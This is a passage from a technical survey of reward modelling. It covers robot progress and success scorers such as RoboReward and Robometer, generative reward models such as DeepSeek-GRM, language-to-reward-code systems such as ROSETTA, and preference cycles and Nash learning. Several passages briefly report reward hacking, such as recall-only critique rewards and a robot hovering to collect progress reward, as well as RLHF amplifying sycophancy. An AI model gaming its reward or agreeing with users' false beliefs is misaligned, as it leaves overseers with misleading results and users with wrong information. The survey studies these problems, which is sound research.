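Lee and colleagues conclude that a general reward model needs synthetic failures, because RoboArena covers only one type of robot. But training on them made no difference on RoboArena's real failures. It helped on the rest of the benchmark, where the failures were generated by the same procedure, so part of the improvement may come from training and testing on similar material. In a typical synthetic failure, a competent robot either does a different task or stops halfway, whereas real robots also fumble, drop things and knock them over.

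### Twenty-two models and two real tasks

The benchmark, RoboRewardBench, has 2,831 examples from 14 types of robot. One person checked each example and discarded it if the score did not fit the video. The table gives the average error for some of the 22 models. If all five scores were equally common, a model that always answered 3 would have an average error of 1.2.

| Model | Whole benchmark | RoboArena only |
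|---|---|---|
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 1.03 |
| RoboReward, 4 billion | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.85 | 1.23 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion | 1.61 | 1.44 |

The larger RoboReward model started as the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, so training on the dataset reduced its error by about a quarter. It was not the best on every type of video, and its error was 1.39 on those of a two-armed robot handling towels. The general-purpose models in the test all date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

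GPT-5 mini's second place is hard to interpret because the model was also used to plan the synthetic failures and approve their scores. The people who checked the examples could also see its explanations. On RoboArena, where people gave the original scores, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, with no further training, did slightly better than GPT-5 mini.

Lee and colleagues then trained a real robot arm on two tasks that the reward model had not been trained on. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

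| Reward during training | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No training (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| A person's judgement of success or failure | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The person's rewards led to the best policies even though they were only binary. This agrees with the simulations, where correct binary rewards worked well but learned binary rewards did not. With 20 trials, RoboReward led to five fewer successes than the person on one task and two fewer on the other, so the size of the gap is uncertain. On the monkey task, RoboReward led to eight more successes than Gemini, which is harder to attribute to luck.

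Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind trained for robotics, made some basic mistakes. It gave a 5 to an attempt that left the drawer closed and a 2 to one that opened it. When Lee and colleagues prompted it to describe the video of the failed attempt, it generated a description in which the gripper closed around the handle and pulled.

### Progress, success and comparison in Robometer

A single score at the end gives a policy no guidance during a long task. But progress in a failed attempt is hard to judge at each moment because it may rise and fall several times. Robometer therefore learns to score frames mainly from demonstrations, and uses failures mainly in comparisons, which only require knowing which of two videos is better. The model is a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL with separate outputs for progress, success and comparison.

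For a demonstration with $T$ sampled frames, the target for frame $t$ is simply the share of the video that has gone by:

$$p_t = \frac{t}{T}.$$

The network divides the range from 0 to 1 into ten bins and predicts a probability for each. Training spreads the target over the two nearest bin centres. With centres at 0.35 and 0.45, a progress of 0.37 is a fifth of the way from one to the other, so the lower bin gets a weight of 0.8 and the upper one 0.2. To turn the predicted probabilities $q_i$ back into a number, Robometer averages the bin centres $z_i$:

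$$\hat p_t = \sum_{i=1}^{10} q_i z_i.$$

For the example, $0.8 \times 0.35 + 0.2 \times 0.45 = 0.37$. Bins can represent an ambiguous frame better than a single number. If a gripper above a table might be about to pick something up or have just put it down, the network can put half the probability near 0.25 and half near 0.85. The reward is still the average, 0.55, so the policy doesn't benefit from the network separating the two possibilities.

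The second output is the probability that the robot has finished the task. The training label is 1 once the task is complete and 0 well before that. Liang and colleagues leave out frames just before completion, where even a careful viewer might be unsure whether the task is finished.

The third output compares two videos for the same instruction. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the network would score each video separately and subtract. Robometer instead processes both videos together and computes

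$$P(1 \succ 2) = \sigma\big(g(\text{video 1}, \text{video 2}, \text{instruction})\big),$$

where $g$ is a single number for the pair. Each video contributes eight frames, so the network can't use length as a sign of quality. This form does not require transitive preferences, and the comparison need not agree with the progress scores of the two videos. The comparisons affect the reward only because the three outputs share a network.

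Liang and colleagues also trained a version with the Bradley–Terry loss. They measured how well each version's final progress scores ordered failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task, using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Tau was 0.64 with the joint comparison and 0.33 with the Bradley–Terry loss. The researchers suggest that a network learns more when it can compare the two videos directly.

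### Where the labels come from

Robometer's training set has 1,059,370 trajectories from 21 types of robot and from people filmed doing everyday tasks. The count includes some runs more than once, because several cameras recorded them or because one long run contains several shorter tasks. No rater compared these videos for the project. Liang and colleagues created the pairs in three ways:

- They paired a successful attempt with a failed or less successful one for the same instruction.
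- They paired a video that matched the instruction with one of a different task, which got a progress of zero throughout.
- They took a demonstration and reversed part of it, so that the robot seemed to undo its work, with progress targets that fell accordingly.

The table shows which of the labels in the two projects rest on human judgement.

| Label | Source |
|---|---|
| Scores for RoboArena attempts, in both datasets | People |
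| A score of 5 for each demonstration in RoboReward | Inferred, because it is a demonstration |
| Scores of 1 to 4 for RoboReward's synthetic failures | AI models (people checked only the test set) |
| Progress of each frame in Robometer's demonstrations | Elapsed time, up to an end point that people estimated for each data source |
| Which attempt succeeded, in Robometer's pairs | People, AI models or simulators, depending on the data source |
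| Robometer's reversed and mismatched videos | Fixed rules |

The automatic labels can be poor. In one data source, a vision-language model had labelled which attempts succeeded. Some tasks in that source were impossible in the scene shown, and others had already begun in the first frame. Liang and colleagues used another vision-language model to help remove 45% of the source.

### Training robots with Robometer

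If the reward at each step were the progress score, a robot could get a higher return by hovering near the goal than by finishing. At a progress of 0.9, fifty more steps would add 45 to the return, while finishing would end the episode. For a single-stage task on a real robot, Liang and colleagues therefore subtracted 1 at every step until success, so that fifty steps of hovering would lower the return by 5. For a two-stage task, they subtracted 2 at every step of the first stage and 1 at every step of the second until success, which also gives the robot a reason to move on to the second stage.

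The robot learned for 10,000 steps, or about 40 minutes, starting from an existing policy. The reward model also determined when the robot had succeeded, so people only had to reset the scene.

| Task | Starting policy | With RoboReward (4 billion) | With Robometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take a bowl from a dish rack and put it on the table | 20% | 55% | 85% |
| Put corn in a pot, then put on the lid | 20% | 20% | 70% |

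False successes explain much of the difference. In the bowl task, 45 of RoboReward's 51 success detections were wrong, often because the robot had moved some other object. All 18 of Robometer's were correct. In the corn task, RoboReward often gave a score of 5 when the corn had landed near the pot, and the robot then moved on to the lid.

The comparison puts RoboReward at a disadvantage because Lee and colleagues trained it to judge finished attempts, whereas Liang and colleagues also used it to score attempts in progress and decide when to stop them. RoboReward's own benchmark is a fairer test. A version of Robometer trained only on RoboReward's data had an average error of 0.75 there, compared with 0.85 for the RoboReward model of the same size. Robometer's training method therefore seems to help even without the larger dataset, but by less than the robot experiments suggest.

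Robometer also helped robots learn from fixed recordings that mixed good and bad attempts. Across two tasks on a type of robot absent from Robometer's training data, success rates averaged 2.4 times those achieved with the best alternative reward.

### Pauses, detours and undone work

Robometer labels the frames of a demonstration as if progress were constant over time. For example, if a person takes ten seconds to guide a robot to put a cup on a shelf, each second counts as a tenth of the progress.

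| Seconds | What happens | Label at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | The robot grips the cup | 0.2 |
| 2–5 | It holds still while the operator adjusts the controls | 0.5 |
| 5–6 | It lifts the cup | 0.6 |
| 6–8 | It drops the cup and lifts it again | 0.8 |
| 8–10 | It puts the cup on the shelf | 1.0 |

During the pause, the label rises by 0.3, from 0.2 to 0.5, although nothing has changed. If a network judged each frame on its own, its best prediction for these identical frames would be their average label, about 0.35, which would do little harm. But a network that also receives the earlier frames could learn to treat a long pause as a sign of progress.

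If the robot must first clear a box off the shelf, a reward based on distance to the cup would penalize it for moving away from the cup. Elapsed time correctly counts this work as progress, but it gives the same credit for two seconds of carrying the cup in the wrong direction. Robometer's scores also depend on how well the instruction describes the intermediate steps. For "Make coffee", its progress scores stalled or sometimes fell during a successful run, while a more detailed instruction produced a steady rise.

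The label is wrong when the robot drops the cup, because it rises from 0.6 at six seconds to 0.8 at eight seconds even though the cup is in the same place at both times. The time labels contain no examples of falling progress, so Robometer needs the reversed videos. These are an imperfect substitute, because the cup in a reversed video moves smoothly back to the table in the gripper instead of falling. Still, training on them seems to help Robometer score some real drops correctly. In one example from Liang and colleagues, Robometer's score falls sharply when a robot drops a marker, while RoboReward's stays high.

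The researchers corrected pauses at the end of videos by hand, because operators often let the recording run after the robot has finished. They watched ten videos from each source, marked when the task was complete, and then applied one end point to the whole source. This was 76% of the way through the video for one source and 95% for many others. The process takes about two minutes per source, but it doesn't correct pauses in the middle of a video. Where the end points varied too much, they used the source only for comparisons.

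A common test of progress models cannot detect these problems. It measures the correlation between predicted progress and time in successful videos, so a model that only tracked time would get a perfect score. Zhang and colleagues point out that such tests measure whether scores follow the order of events, not whether they measure progress. The table shows this for three versions of Robometer, tested on videos from scenes outside the training data.

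| Training | Correlation with time | Kendall's tau for attempts of different quality |
|---|---|---|
| Time labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Time labels and comparisons, no failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Time labels, comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 |

The correlation with time hardly changed, but the ability to tell good attempts from bad ones doubled. Removing the reversed videos from the full version lowered Kendall's tau to 0.48, more than removing either of the other kinds of pair did.

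Robometer still has trouble distinguishing slow progress from no progress. Liang and colleagues used it to flag failures in 100 attempts on seven tasks, mainly by checking whether its progress score was falling over a short window. On average across the tasks, this method caught 77% of the failures but also flagged 30% of the successes.

The results from Wu and colleagues suggest that elapsed time is hard to recover from images. They labelled frames at eleven evenly spaced points in each video, from 0.0 to 1.0. After training, their progress model predicted the exact label 13.9% of the time, compared with 13.1% before training and 9.1% for random guessing. Its average error was 0.30. If the test frames were spread evenly over the eleven levels, as the training frames were, always predicting 0.5 would give a smaller error, 0.27. Some disagreement with the labels may be correct, for example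 when two demonstrators reach the same state at different speeds. This model still helped policies most in their simulations, but that does not show that its scores measure progress accurately, since a policy can learn from any score that is usually higher for better behaviour.

A related approach predicts how far the robot still has to go. According to Liang and colleagues, π*0.6, a robot model that Physical Intelligence presented in 2025, uses a value function for the distance to the goal. If distance means the number of steps left, this is the value of a state when every step has a reward of −1. The cup on the table then has the same expected distance before and after the robot drops it, provided the same policy carries on, because any value estimate depends on the policy.

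Both kinds of score must also account for what has already happened. When a robot has to put several identical objects in a box, the first and second picks may look almost the same. Zhang and colleagues note that a model without memory may therefore assign them the same progress, and that a short window of frames helps only if it includes the earlier pick. Robometer takes only eight frames from the whole attempt so far, so it can miss a brief event in a long task. Cameras also cannot show how firmly a gripper holds an object, so the score may stay high until the object slips.

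## Judgements written as text or code in generative reward models and ROSETTA

A five-level score for a robot's attempt doesn't show whether the robot picked up the wrong mug or dropped the right one. *Generative reward models* write an assessment in ordinary language before they give a score or verdict. In robotics, language models also turn people's remarks into rewards written as code. Both approaches assume that people can put their reasons into words and that a language model interprets them as intended. Generative reward models also assume that the written reasons determine the score, and research from 2026 casts doubt on this.

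### Principles, critiques and scores in DeepSeek-GRM

DeepSeek-GRM, presented by DeepSeek in 2025, is a language model that reads a prompt and one or more answers. It first writes *principles*, which are standards chosen for that prompt. It then writes a *critique* of the answers against those principles and gives each answer a score from 1 to 10, which a short program extracts from the text. For the user who is panicking about a presentation, it might write that a good reply acknowledges the stress and gives advice the user can follow tonight. It might then give a 4 to the reply that only says to stop overthinking and an 8 to the kinder one.

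In the first of two training stages, the developers sampled several assessments of each training example. They discarded assessments whose scores contradicted the human label, along with examples that the model always got right, and fine-tuned the model on the rest. In the second stage, reinforcement learning gave the model +1 when the answer that people preferred received the highest score, and −1 otherwise. Because the reward depends only on which answer scores highest, the principles and critiques go unchecked, and scores of 9 and 2 earn the same +1 as 6 and 5. Nothing in this reward determines how large the gap between scores should be, whereas in a Bradley–Terry model disagreement among raters does.

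The model generates text with some randomness, so it can score the same answers differently each time. DeepSeek's method adds up the scores from several assessments, as in this invented example.

| Assessment | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | 8 | 5 |
| 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Sum | 28 | 25 |

The sum also gives a finer scale, because four scores can add up to anything from 4 to 40. A second, scalar reward model can score the assessments so that only the best ones are included in the sum. DeepSeek-GRM with 27 billion parameters averaged 69.9% on four benchmarks with a single assessment, 71.0% with the sum of 32, and 72.8% when the second model selected which of the 32 to include.

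These gains are small for 32 times as much generated text. Repeating a judgement removes random errors but strengthens consistent ones. If a model judges a pair correctly 60% of the time, a majority vote of five independent judgements is right 68% of the time. If it is right only 40% of the time, the vote lowers this to 32%. Selecting good assessments can help with pairs the model usually misjudges, which may be why it produced larger gains than adding up the scores.

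### The probability of "yes"

A language model can also give a score without writing anything. Engineers ask it whether an answer is good and use the probability that its next token is "yes" as the reward. TOPReward does the same for robot videos, using the probability of "true".

This method is closer to the scalar head than it looks. With $h$ as in the scalar head, and $w_v$ for the last layer's weights for token $v$, the log-odds of "yes" against "no" are

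$$\log\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})} = (w_{\text{yes}} - w_{\text{no}}) \cdot h.$$

Scoring an answer by the log-odds of "yes" is equivalent to using a scalar head whose weights come from the model's vocabulary instead of being random at first, so it can give sensible scores before any training on comparisons. Suppose "yes" and "no" are the only possible replies, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 for one answer and 0.6 for another. The log-odds are then 1.4 and 0.4, and a Bradley–Terry link would give the first answer a 73% chance of winning.

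Computing the "yes" probability takes one pass through the network, while a written assessment can take hundreds of tokens. The probability also varies smoothly, whereas a written score of 7 doesn't show whether the model nearly wrote 8. But with this method the model can't write out a calculation or check a claim before giving its judgement.

### Rubrics

A *rubric* is a list of criteria for a good answer. A language model checks each criterion separately, and a program adds up the points:

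$$r(x,y) = \sum_k w_k\,c_k(x,y),$$

where $c_k$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $k$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_k$ is the number of points. A rubric for summarising a lease might give 3 points for stating the rent, 2 for stating the notice period and 5 for inventing no clauses.

The rubric score is a weighted sum like Sadigh's, with a language model measuring the features. Anyone can see where an answer lost points. But an answer that states the rent and the notice period and also invents a clause scores 5, the same as an answer that invents nothing and mentions neither. A sum always lets points on one criterion make up for another, so a designer who considers invention unacceptable needs a rule that caps the total. The score also leaves out anything missing from the list, just as the driving model left out hard braking.

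Longer lists of criteria leave fewer gaps but require more checks. Scoring eight sampled answers against twenty criteria takes 160 checks for one prompt. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that open-ended tasks involve so many criteria, often unstated, that checking them all would take too much work and still leave the assessment incomplete. It instead uses a critic to look for the criterion an answer is most likely to fail.

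DeepSeek-GRM generates new principles for each prompt instead of using a fixed list. This makes it less consistent, because two assessments of the same answer can apply different standards.

### Whether the reasons support the verdict

A reward model that only has to name the better of two answers can be right half the time by guessing, so training on verdicts alone can reward bad reasoning. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* with two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. The reward model rates both as accurate and picks the first for its structure, whereas the human critic picks the first because the second contains historical errors.

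They measured how often correct verdicts rested on flawed critiques in HelpSteer3, a dataset that includes critiques written by people. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each model's critique with the human one. The critique was flawed for 26% of Gemini's own correct verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of those from a generative reward model with 7 billion parameters. In mathematics, correct answers with invalid reasoning were very rare, because a numerical answer is hard to guess.

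A critique counts as "flawed" here if it misses too many of the human's points, even if it makes a valid point that the human left out. The researchers checked this measure on 49 examples, and Gemini's labels matched theirs on 45. Without the human critique to compare with, Gemini's labels matched on 36, and those of the cheaper GPT-4o mini matched on 13. Human reasons therefore seem hard to replace with another model's judgements, though the sample is small.

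To train a better reward model, Wang and colleagues extract the main arguments from both critiques and compute their F1 similarity. F1 combines *precision*, the share of the model's arguments that match the human's, with *recall*, the share of the human's arguments that the model found:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

If the human gives two reasons and the model gives three, including both of the human's, precision is 0.67, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8. Recall alone would reward a model for listing as many faults as possible, and the researchers found that using it alone tended to cause reward hacking.

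The reward for a properly formatted critique is 0 if the verdict is wrong, 1 if it is right, and $1 + \lambda$ if it is right and F1 is above 0.5, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Most preference datasets contain no human critiques, so a second model, MetaRM, learns to predict the bonus where they are missing. It keeps learning during training because the critiques change. Giving the bonus only where human critiques existed worked worse than giving no bonus.

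A 7-billion-parameter reward model averaged 63.4% on seven benchmarks when trained with the full method and 61.6% when trained on verdicts alone. (The paper reports 64.8% for the full method, but its seven scores average 63.4%.) The effect on policies was larger. Four language model judges preferred the answers of a policy trained with the new reward model 52% of the time and those of a policy trained with the verdict-only model 39% of the time. The first policy's answers were shorter, so a preference for longer answers does not explain the difference.

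The critiques became more specific, with more uses of "incorrect" and "unusable" and fewer of "comprehensive" and "clear". But a critique that matches people's reasons might still not influence the verdict. A more direct test would be to change the critique before the model gives its verdict and see whether the verdict changes.

### Quick verdicts, slow verdicts and the order of answers

Written assessments are most useful on difficult pairs. In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed that generative models did better than scalar ones on the hard cases of the RM-Bench benchmark and worse on the easy cases. They trained one model to judge both ways. It first gives a quick verdict based on the probabilities it assigns to "A" and "B" as the next token, and writes out its reasoning only when it is unsure.

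The quick verdict uses a Bradley–Terry loss with an unusual score, the probability of the label itself:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(p(\text{"A"}) - p(\text{"B"})\big).$$

The gap between two probabilities can't exceed 1, so this formula never predicts a preference stronger than 73%. Whether 80% or 99% of raters choose A, the best fit gives the label "A" a probability of 1. The quick verdict can therefore look certain about pairs on which a fifth of raters disagree.

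Slow reasoning starts only if the probabilities of "A" and "B" are close and a noticeable share of the probability has gone to other tokens. The table gives accuracy for the version with 8 billion parameters, and the tokens the combined method saved compared with always writing out the reasoning.

| Benchmark | Always quick | Always slow | Combined | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 87.5 | 91.9 | 92.0 | 39.1% |
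| RM-Bench | 80.3 | 88.2 | 87.9 | 22.3% |
| JudgeBench | 65.1 | 72.4 | 73.0 | 6.2% |
| Average | 77.6 | 84.2 | 84.3 | 22.5% |

The combined method loses almost no accuracy, but it saves little on JudgeBench, the hardest of the three benchmarks, where the model's confidence is usually low. The benefit in training would depend on how many of the policy's answers are easy to tell apart, and that number may shrink as the policy improves and its answers become more alike.

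Training a scalar reward model on more data can be an alternative to generating written judgements. Wu and colleagues list a scalar model built on the same 8-billion-parameter network that averages 83.2 and beats the combined method on RewardBench and JudgeBench. It was trained on about 20 million annotations, a thousand times as many examples as the combined method used. Model size also affects which type scores higher. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the best 8-billion-parameter scalar model averaged 68.7%, ahead of their 7-billion-parameter generative model. Their 32-billion-parameter version averaged 73.0%, ahead of a 70-billion-parameter scalar model at 71.8%. Checking critiques made each training step 26% longer for the smaller generative model and 17% longer for the larger one.

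When a model reads two answers together, its verdict can depend on which comes first. Scoring each answer separately avoids this problem. Suppose the true log-odds in favour of A are 0.5, and coming first adds 1. With A first, the model prefers A with probability $\sigma(1.5) = 0.82$. With B first, it prefers B with probability $\sigma(-0.5 + 1) = 0.62$, so the verdict reverses. Averaging the log-odds for A over both orders gives $(1.5 - 0.5)/2 = 0.5$, which removes the bias but doubles the computation. DeepSeek-GRM instead shuffles the answers before each assessment, which has the same effect on average. These remedies work only if the advantage of coming first is about the same for every pair.

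Human raters also show position bias. Those in HelpSteer2-Preference rated the second answer "slightly better" more often than they did the first. A policy trained on such labels doesn't learn this bias because it writes one answer at a time, but a reward model that reads both answers can.

### From a remark to reward code

Suppose a robot arm carries a plate past a wine glass, and the person watching asks for it to go "slower near the glass". A comparison would convey this poorly. Tien, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Robot Behavior via Comparative Language Feedback*, describe a user who must choose between a robot that moves quickly close to fragile objects and one that moves slowly far from them. Whichever the user picks, the choice mixes a preference about speed with one about distance. A language model could turn the remark directly into a few lines of code:

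```python
distance = norm(gripper_position - glass_position)  # metres
speed = norm(gripper_velocity)                      # metres per second
near = distance < 0.15
excess = max(0, speed - 0.05)
reward = task_reward - 10 * near * excess
```

At 10 centimetres from the glass and a speed of 0.20 metres per second, the robot loses $10 \times 0.15 = 1.5$ at every step, while at 16 centimetres it loses nothing. The written text does determine the score here, because the computer runs it as code.

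The difficulty is now in translating the remark into code. The remark contains none of the three numbers in the code, and the person may only have wanted the robot to halve its speed. The code also measures only the gripper, so the robot could still sweep its elbow past the glass at full speed. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, requires that the code compile, run and reflect what the person intended. A program can check whether the code compiles and runs. Zhang and colleagues point out that a reward written as code is easy to read and change, but it can be exact and still misaligned if the available measurements leave out something important.

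In *Residual Reward Models*, a language model wrote a reward for a walking robot. It correctly included terms for forward speed, upright posture and height, but its formula penalised walking faster than 1 metre per second, which the task did not forbid, and the reward as a whole favoured not walking. The researchers deliberately used the code without revising it. Eureka, an earlier system, has the language model rewrite its code after seeing a summary of how training went.

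Understanding what a speaker meant can also require looking beyond the literal instruction. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) considers a customer who asks a booking system for "the JetBlue flight". If that flight is also expensive, a system that learned only from the choice might conclude that the customer likes expensive flights. The wording suggests that the customer cared about the airline, but leaves their attitude to price uncertain. Similarly, someone who mentions the glass may care about all fragile objects or only about this one.

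### ROSETTA

Srivastava, Wang and colleagues, in *ROSETTA*, published in 2026, turn a person's remarks into reward code one after another, even when a new remark changes the goal. The process has three steps:

- *Grounding* works out what the remark refers to. Given "no, get it to the center", a language model uses images of the robot's last attempt and the earlier remarks to identify the ball and the target. It also keeps an earlier request to start further back.
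- *Staging* breaks the new goal into a plan, such as reaching the ball, gripping it and placing it in the corner of a bin.
- *Coding* writes a reward for each stage and corrects errors.

The system produces several versions of the code and trains a policy on each. The person then watches videos of the results and picks a favourite.

The researchers tested 116 remarks in five simulated settings with a robot arm, using annotators hired online. The policies succeeded 87% of the time on average, and 86% of the remarks led to behaviour that satisfied the annotator more than before. When a remark changed the task, ROSETTA did clearly better than Eureka and a similar system, Text2Reward. When a remark only corrected a mistake, the three did about equally well. Each system had one attempt per remark, which suits ROSETTA, because the other two were designed to refine a fixed goal over several rounds.

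The success rate depends on a condition that the generated code defines, so it can be high when the robot does the wrong thing. Sometimes ROSETTA largely ignored an unusually worded remark and returned almost the same code as before, and the robot then succeeded at the old task. An annotator can also prefer a policy with a low success rate. One asked for the ball to be pushed next to a bin rather than picked up, and chose a policy with a gentle, ineffective push and a success rate of zero over policies that lifted the ball to the right spot. The remark had not made clear that this annotator cared more about how the ball was moved than where it ended up.

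Grounding helped most with remarks that depended on earlier ones. Without it, the average satisfaction score for these remarks fell from 80 to 68 out of 100. But building on earlier code can preserve errors. In one case, the code set the gripper's target 10 centimetres above an apple, but the robot still learned the task. The next version kept the offset, and the robot never picked up the apple.

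Annotators could word their remarks freely, but the researchers asked them to avoid requests that depend on history, such as pausing above a ball before continuing down. The reward code had little or no information about the past, so the best policies paused and never continued. The memoryless rewards that Christiano and colleagues summed over clips have the same limitation. Writing the reward in code does not remove it unless the code includes a variable that records whether the pause has already happened.

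### Remarks as labels on states

*From Words To Rewards* (Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi, 2026) uses a language model to label examples rather than to write a formula. In the main test, an agent on a grid had to follow a path that only the person could see. The language model received the person's remark, the agent's route and the positions of landmarks such as a clock. It returned a list of squares, each labelled 1 (on the path) or 0 (off it). For example, given the remark "Go above the clock", it labelled the square above the clock 1, even if the agent had never been there.

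The reward model keeps a beta distribution for each square, which starts with 0.5 imaginary labels of each kind. After $n_1$ positive and $n_0$ negative labels, the expected reward is

$$\frac{n_1 + 0.5}{n_1 + n_0 + 1},$$

so one positive label raises it from 0.5 to 0.75 and a second raises it to 0.83. Labels from different remarks simply add up, and a wrong label can be outvoted.

Twenty-six people took part. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent followed the path exactly after four rounds of feedback.

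| Feedback | Exact path |
|---|---|
| Remarks, with advice on wording | 25.5% |
| Remarks, without advice | 0% |
| Comparisons of two routes | 0% |
| Correct label for every square visited | 25.0% |

Without advice, one participant wrote "follow the gray path until you reach the star", although the language model had no information about either. Others referred to earlier attempts that it had not been given. Even when people were advised to describe good and bad places using the landmarks, only about 71% of the labels were correct, compared with 64% for the labels implied by comparisons. These results show that people can express useful reasons in words, but they may first have to learn what the model can interpret. Exact success is a strict measure, and comparisons did reduce the agent's errors.

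For "slower near the glass", this method would label the moments when the arm was close and moving fast as bad. The reward network would estimate the distance and speed limit from these labels, so the method would not have to choose them. But the states would have to include speed, and with only a few labels from one run, the network could instead learn that being near the glass is bad at any speed.

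A remark can also stand in for a comparison. Tien and colleagues trained a network to represent trajectories and remarks as lists of numbers, so that adding the remark "move faster" ($\psi$) to a trajectory ($\phi$) gives a faster imaginary one. *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024) then assumes that the person prefers the imaginary trajectory to the one on screen. If the reward is a weighted sum, the Bradley–Terry probability is

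$$\sigma\big(w \cdot (\phi + \psi) - w \cdot \phi\big) = \sigma(w \cdot \psi).$$

The trajectory cancels out, so "slower" has the same effect on the weights whether the robot was moving far too fast or only slightly too fast. The method also assumes that the person prefers the change they asked for to the others they could have asked for. Under this assumption, a comment about speed near the glass also implies that nothing else about the run needed changing more.

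## Comparisons that no single score can reproduce

Nearly all the reward models so far give each answer or clip one score, so they always rank the options. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives an invented example of preferences that no ranking fits. Of four answers to a user with a false belief, *a* and *b* are sycophantic, meaning that they agree with the belief, while *c* and *d* correct it. Raters prefer *b* to *d* 98% of the time, *d* to *c* 94% of the time and *c* to *b* 64% of the time. Any ranking of *b*, *c* and *d* contradicts at least one of these majorities.

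The table compares the raters' choices with the predictions of the best Bradley–Terry fit.

| Comparison | Raters | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|
| *b* over *d* | 98% | 58% |
| *d* over *c* | 94% | 40% |
| *c* over *b* | 64% | 53% |
| *d* over *a* | 87% | 50% |
| *c* over *a* | 59% | 60% |
| *b* over *a* | 51% | 57% |

The fit gives *c* the highest score, although *c* nearly always loses to *d*. More data would not help, because the scores are already fitted to unlimited comparisons.

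The misfit can reverse what the reward favours overall. Across pairs of one agreeing and one correcting answer, the raters' log-odds favour agreement by 0.32 on average, but the fitted scores average 0.07 higher for corrections. The error favours honesty here, but it would favour sycophancy if *a* and *b* were the corrections and the numbers stayed the same.

### How consistent raters produce a cycle

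People can have preferences like these without being confused. Suppose three raters compare a short answer (A), a detailed one (B) and a funny one (C).

| Rater | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Three raters can each rank answers A, B and C consistently, yet two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This cycle is the Condorcet paradox, known in voting theory since the eighteenth century. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same score, so it predicts an even split for every pair, while the actual split is 67 to 33.

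The three groups can differ in size. In the version in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the cycle persists as long as each has less than half of the raters. If one group has more than half, its favourite answer beats both others and the cycle disappears.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out that reward models with several outputs, such as separate ratings for helpfulness and correctness, still cannot represent cyclic preferences, because they add these outputs into a single total and rank answers by it.

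### A model that reads both answers

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) replaces scores for single answers with a network that takes the prompt $x$ and two answers, $y$ and $y'$, together. The network returns the probability $P(y \succ y' \mid x)$ that a randomly chosen person prefers $y$ to $y'$. Robometer's comparison of two videos has the same form. Training again maximises the probability of the raters' choices, but the probabilities for different pairs no longer have to be consistent with a single score for each answer.

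Without scores, a policy has nothing to maximise until it has an opponent. Munos and his co-authors therefore compare whole policies. $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the probability that a person prefers an answer from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$, and the goal is the policy that does best against its strongest opponent:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

This is a game in which each player picks a policy and tries to win the comparison. Its solution, $\pi^*$, is a Nash equilibrium, so no other policy beats it more than half the time. With the three raters above, $\pi^*$ produces each answer a third of the time. Any answer beats one of the three, loses to another and ties with itself, so it wins half the time on average against $\pi^*$. In the example with four answers, $\pi^*$ produces *b* 42% of the time, *c* 45%, *d* 13% and *a* never.

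If one answer beats every other, the policy always writes that answer. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) connects this solution to a voting rule called a maximal lottery, which likewise chooses at random among options only when no option beats all the others.

Munos and colleagues argue that the mixture represents a divided population better than a reward model does. In the example of A, B and C, suppose the three groups make up 34%, 33% and 33% of raters. A then scores slightly higher than the others, so a policy that maximises the score always writes A. If the groups shift to 32%, 34% and 34%, it always writes C. The equilibrium policy changes much less. It writes A, B and C 34%, 32% and 34% of the time before the shift, and 32%, 36% and 32% after it. However, a KL penalty would also make the score-maximising policy change less abruptly, and some designers may not want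 a chatbot to choose at random between answers to a contested question.

Maximizing the average score and maximizing the win rate can lead to different policies even when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. Suppose three answers have scores of 0, 0.69 and 2.2, and the policy may write the best answer only half as often as the worst. A mixture of two-thirds worst and one-third best has an average score of 0.73, above the middle answer's 0.69, but the middle answer beats that mixture 50.5% of the time. This happens because a very high score can raise the average a great deal, while a win counts the same however large the gap in scores. A strong KL penalty can restrict how often the policy writes each answer in roughly this way.

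### Scores that depend on which answers were sampled

A misspecified reward model has another weakness, which Munos and colleagues prove in two steps. With unlimited data, the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to the score of an answer $z$ is

$$\pi(z)\big[P(z \succ \pi) - P_{BT}(z \succ \pi)\big],$$

where $\pi$ is the distribution that supplied the answers and $P_{BT}$ is the fitted model's prediction. At the best fit this is zero, so the model reproduces each answer's average win rate against the sampled answers, even if it gets every individual pair wrong. It follows that if no set of scores can match all the pairs, sampling the same answers in different proportions can change the gaps between their scores.

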